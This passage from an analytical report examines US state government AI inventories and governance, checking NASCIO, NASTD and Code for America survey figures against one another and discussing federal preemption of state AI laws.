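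Security is the most common reason states give for withholding information, but they apply it unevenly. In 2022 Vermont named CrowdStrike's software and gave its cost as $780,000. The 2026 edition has one entry called "Security Tools" that names no products, so the count of 26 probably understates the number of systems. Connecticut still names CrowdStrike. A product's name alone seems unlikely to help an attacker much, though Vermont may face some risk that Connecticut has overlooked.

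Laws in Connecticut, Maryland and New York let officials withhold certain details for security reasons. California goes much further by refusing to release any of its GenAI list, and its own experience with fraud detection counts against that refusal. In 2025 the Employment Development Department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used its fraud-scoring algorithm, because the information might help criminals. A year later the state found it could publish the entry described above by leaving out the rules and thresholds that a fraudster would want.

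The inventories reveal little of vendors' confidential information. The published fields cover what a product does and who supplies it, and none requires source code or a model's design. New York's statute also lets officials withhold anything the state's freedom-of-information law protects from disclosure.

A more serious objection is that inventories take staff time. California's technology department sent agencies weekly reminders before its first deadline, and Vermont has gone more than three years without completing the cost column in its inventory. Testing systems costs far more than listing them. Legislative staff in California estimated that a 2024 bill requiring risk assessments for algorithms behind "consequential" decisions would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A state could reasonably keep a short public form for every system and require detailed assessments only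 for the few that affect people's benefits, liberty or education.

Copeland and Glaberson object to relying on disclosure at all, arguing that it concedes that agencies may adopt these systems and then builds an expensive bureaucracy that makes their use normal. Their criticism is strongest for states that only list their systems. Connecticut's law goes further, requiring continuing assessments since February 2024 to ensure that no system causes unlawful discrimination. A bill introduced in the Vermont General Assembly in January 2026, *An act relating to the Agency of Digital Services*, proposed letting the technology agency request an end to the use of a hazardous system. The inventory section of Vermont's law, current through the 2026 session, does not include this power.

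## What patterns do NASCIO's surveys show, and how far can they be trusted?

In the summer of 2025, 84% of the CIOs who answered NASCIO's annual survey said their state had an inventory of GenAI uses, up from 61% a year earlier. If they are right, far more states have inventories than the few that have made theirs public. All four GenAI measures with published figures for both years rose, but two of the increases are small enough that changes in who answered could explain them.

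The table combines three editions of the State CIO Survey, with dashes marking missing figures. NASCIO's *The 2024 State CIO Survey* (2024) gives figures only for the four measures that more than 60% of respondents selected. For 2026, StateScoop reported a figure for one of these measures, governance frameworks.

| What CIOs said their state had in place | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on responsible use, security and ethics | 67% | 88% | – |
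| Inventory or documentation of uses | 61% | 84% | – |
| Advisory committees and task forces | 78% | 82% | – |
| Enterprise policies on development and use | 72% | 76% | – |
| Employee training | – | 71% | – |
| Governance framework | – | 65% | 78% |
| Data governance | – | 53% | – |
| Procurement terms and contract provisions | – | 41% | – |
| Disclosure by software providers | – | 41% | – |
| Transparency and accountability | – | 41% | – |
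| Work on effects on operations and the workforce | – | 27% | – |
| Dedicated GenAI funding | – | 25% | – |

By 2025 most states had rules for their own staff and a committee to discuss them. Far fewer had measures that bind vendors or make agencies answerable to the public, and only a quarter had set money aside. The share of CIOs whose staff used GenAI in their daily work rose from 53% to 82%, a bigger increase than for any of the four controls. CIOs' offices probably adopt such tools earlier than other agencies, so that figure may overstate use across state government.

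### From percentages to states

Percentages can make a survey of about 50 people look more precise than it is. The 2025 figures all fit 51 answers, so 84% means that 43 states and territories reported an inventory. Only 13 had dedicated funding.

The 2024 figures need more care because 72% can't be a share of that year's 49 respondents; 35 would be 71% and 36 would be 73%. All four figures fit 46 answers, so three CIOs probably skipped the question. The group also changed slightly in 2025, when Maryland, Nebraska and American Samoa joined and Louisiana dropped out.

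On these numbers, the number of respondents with inventories rose from 28 in 2024 to 43 in 2025. Even if the three newcomers and the three CIOs who skipped the question all had inventories already, at least nine other governments must have changed their answer. The same calculation gives at least eight for responsible-use rules. Task forces rose only from 36 to 42, and enterprise policies from 33 to 39. The same six governments could account for both increases, so the surveys don't establish that either measure spread.

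The increase in governance frameworks looks more substantial. If about as many CIOs answered in 2026 as in 2025, the rise from 65% to 78% means about seven more governments had frameworks. But the 2025 question was about GenAI, while StateScoop describes the 2026 result as covering AI frameworks generally, and a state might have one kind of framework without the other.

A state's answer can also change because its CIO has changed. NASCIO reported that the median CIO tenure in 2025 was just over two years, and Robinson counted 23 changes of CIO across 2024 and 2025. A new CIO may have a different idea of what counts as a framework, and NASCIO doesn't ask respondents to attach one.

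The answer options are broad too. A CIO could reasonably select "Responsible use, flexible guardrails, security, ethics" if the state has binding standards with an approval process, or if it has only a short memo telling staff not to paste confidential data into a chatbot. Both count equally towards the 88%. CIOs also depend on what agencies tell them, and California's agencies reported no high-risk systems until the technology department questioned their answers.

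### A different survey of the same states

The National Association of State Technology Directors (NASTD) represents the technology staff who carry out CIOs' policies. NASTD's *Research Revisited* (2025) reports on an October 2025 survey of 37 respondents. The survey found that 70% of states had an inventory of AI applications, up from 67% in 2024. NASCIO's figure rose by 23 percentage points over roughly the same period.

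The two associations' starting percentages represent the same number of states. According to McCullough, in *Where Are States Using AI?*, eight of the 50 states didn't answer the technology directors' 2024 survey, so its 67% was 28 states. NASCIO's 61% also comes to 28.

By 2025, the NASCIO and NASTD surveys had conflicting answers about which governments had inventories. All 37 of NASTD's respondents came from states or territories that had also answered NASCIO's survey that summer, along with 14 others. Even if all 14 others told NASCIO they had inventories, 29 of the shared 37 must have said the same, yet only 26 told NASTD they had one. Assuming everyone answered the question, at least three governments gave different answers within a few months. The true number is probably higher, since it would be surprising if all 14 had inventories.

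The wording may explain some of this. NASTD asked whether the state was "capturing an inventory of AI applications". NASCIO's option also covers "documenting uses", which a state could claim with a partial list, and it concerns only GenAI. The respondents may also differ in how directly they are involved in the work. Neither association checked the lists, but NASTD's question is narrower, so its 70% is the safer estimate of how many of those 37 governments had an actual inventory. That figure can't be generalized to the whole country because 14 states are missing, including California and New York, where reporters found some of the clearest omissions.

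The surveys are easier to reconcile on procurement. NASTD found that 27% of states had preferred contract language for buying AI, up from 9%, and that another 62% were considering it. NASCIO's 41% covers procurement terms of any kind, so the two figures could both be right. In both surveys, contract terms were much less common than internal rules.

NASTD's results also show how a rising total can hide a lack of progress. The share of states with a clear definition of AI for policy purposes rose from 74% to 87%, but the share that had also communicated the definition fell from 52% to 49%. All of the growth therefore came from states that had a definition but had not communicated it to the people it applied to.

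### State AI officers

Most of the officials who answered NASCIO's State AI Officer Survey, from 33 states and territories, are new to their jobs, and about three-quarters said they were the first to hold their role as currently defined.

StateScoop's account doesn't give the number of respondents for each question, and most of the percentages can't be shares of 33. The counts below best fit the rounded percentages.

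| What state AI officers reported | Share | Likely count |
|---|---|---|
| First to hold the role as now defined | 76% | 25 of 33 |
| Jurisdiction over all executive branch agencies | 72% | 23 of 32 |
| Can set statewide AI policy alone | 44% | 14 of 32 |
| Share that power with another body | 16% | 5 of 32 |
| State has no dedicated AI budget | 56% | 18 of 32 |
| Too few staff is among the biggest challenges | 75% | 24 of 32 |
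| State has a process for reviewing proposed uses | 83% | 25 of 30 or 24 of 29 |

The 44% is therefore probably 14 states and territories. That is far fewer than the 46 or more states where NASCIO found someone in charge of AI, although some states that didn't answer may also have officers with this power. Just over half of the respondents said they could enforce compliance with AI policies, so some officers must be able to enforce rules that they can't write alone.

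State CIOs created most of the posts by directive, without a statute or executive order. State chief data officers, who manage how agencies collect and share data, have a firmer legal basis. In the *2025 State CDO Survey* (2025) by the Beeck Center, a research centre at Georgetown University, 44% of respondents said a statute had established the role, and 19% named a CIO's directive. The AI posts are vulnerable because CIOs stay for about two years and can usually withdraw a directive as easily as issue one.

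NASCIO argues that AI officers should have full authority to set and enforce standards across state government. Agencies then wouldn't have to work out their own rules, and cooperation would be easier, but the reported results include no comparison between states whose officers have this authority and those whose officers don't. A limited mandate may matter little if the officer works for a CIO who can issue the policy, but it matters more if agencies can ignore both of them.

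The survey is least reliable as a guide to the whole country, because it went to states that already had someone in charge of AI. Among respondents, 97% said their state had AI policies or guidance. That is close to the 49 of 51 jurisdictions in Smarsh's review, so the selection may not have distorted this answer much. It could have a larger effect on answers about review processes and staffing, because states with no AI officer presumably have less of both, and overworked officials may be less likely to respond.

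### An outside rating

Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, used a different method for its *Government AI Landscape Analysis*, published in April 2026. Its researchers rated the 50 states and Washington, D.C., as early, developing, established or advanced in each of four stages, relying mainly on orders, laws, agency documents and news coverage.

| Stage | Early | Developing | Established | Advanced |
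|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness: leadership, staff skills and infrastructure | 8 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Piloting | 10 | 18 | 19 | 4 |
| Implementation: AI in routine operations | 26 | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Impact: measuring results and learning from them | 29 | 15 | 7 | 0 |

Overall, states have made the most progress in setting up governance and the least in finding out whether their AI systems work, which supports the pattern in NASCIO's surveys. Code for America also raised its readiness rating for 18 states between 2025 and 2026 and lowered none, so the growth in NASCIO's surveys is less likely to be due only to generous answers.

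Code for America rated only 26 of the 51 jurisdictions "established" or "advanced" for readiness, at a time when more than 80% of CIOs were reporting rules, inventories and task forces. The results differ mostly because NASCIO asks whether something exists, while Code for America judges how developed it is and also considers training and data systems. Kansas, for example, has had a GenAI policy since 2023 but is still rated "early".

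Code for America's ratings also have problems. Virginia is rated only "developing" for readiness, despite requiring a cabinet secretary to approve new uses of AI. Louisiana is rated "early" for both piloting and implementation but "developing" for impact, which is odd because each stage is supposed to build on the one before. The report also states that New Jersey and Georgia reached the advanced level for experimentation in 2025 and that no state has since moved backward, yet its 2026 table rates both "established" for piloting.

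The assessment is also not fully independent of the states, which could comment on drafts and correct them. This probably reduced factual mistakes, but it let officials argue for a better rating. A state that publishes a lot will look more advanced than one that does the same work but publishes less about it.

### NASCIO's interest in the figures

NASCIO also cites states' progress when it argues against preemption in Washington. In its 2026 advocacy paper, NASCIO takes credit for leading a coalition of state and local associations against a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress left out of its 2025 budget act. When Robinson presented the 2024 survey results to state legislators in February 2025, his slides covered the association's federal priorities, including AI.

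Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*, reported in September that preserving states' right to regulate AI was still one of NASCIO's priorities for Congress. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced recommendations from a bipartisan council of governors, including some on how to divide responsibility for AI between the states and the federal government.

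None of this suggests that NASCIO has altered its results. It publishes many findings that are awkward for its members, including the low figures for funding and transparency. In his January 2026 slides, Robinson listed "lack of robust enterprise governance" as the top challenge states face with GenAI, a few slides after showing that 65% of them had a governance framework. But awkward findings can also help NASCIO, which asks the federal government for money and expertise and wants more authority for AI officers. Its interest is more likely to affect which numbers it emphasises and how generously it words the answer options.

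In the 2025 survey, CIOs broadly supported national baselines on matters such as transparency, privacy and bias, provided that states could go further. They also wanted federal funding and consistent procurement language, but opposed preemption and rigid mandates. In a statement that appears to date from November 2025, NASCIO similarly called for a "federal baseline" that leaves state protections in place.

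A baseline of that kind wouldn't give companies the single set of rules the federal government says they need. President Trump made the case for one in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the executive order he signed on 11 December 2025. He argued that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states are in effect regulating companies beyond their borders. He also objected that some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and gave Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example.

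The argument about cost is serious for a small company that sells in many states. NASCIO's surveys are weak evidence against it because they show that states are writing rules for their own employees and agencies, not whether 50 legislatures can regulate private developers without imposing conflicting demands. The cost of complying with Colorado's law is also no reason to stop a state from listing its own software.

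The December order partly reflects this difference. It directs two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but they may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on state governments' own procurement and use of AI. State laws on child safety and most regulation of data centre infrastructure are also exempt.

That exemption applies only to the proposed legislation. The order's sections on suing states, cutting some of their federal funding, and having the Commerce Department identify burdensome state laws contain no matching exemption for government's own use of AI. A rule about when a caseworker may use a chatbot is an unlikely target because it costs AI companies almost nothing. California's plan to require certifications from AI vendors is a more likely target because the state has openly said it wants to use its purchasing to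 change how those companies behave.
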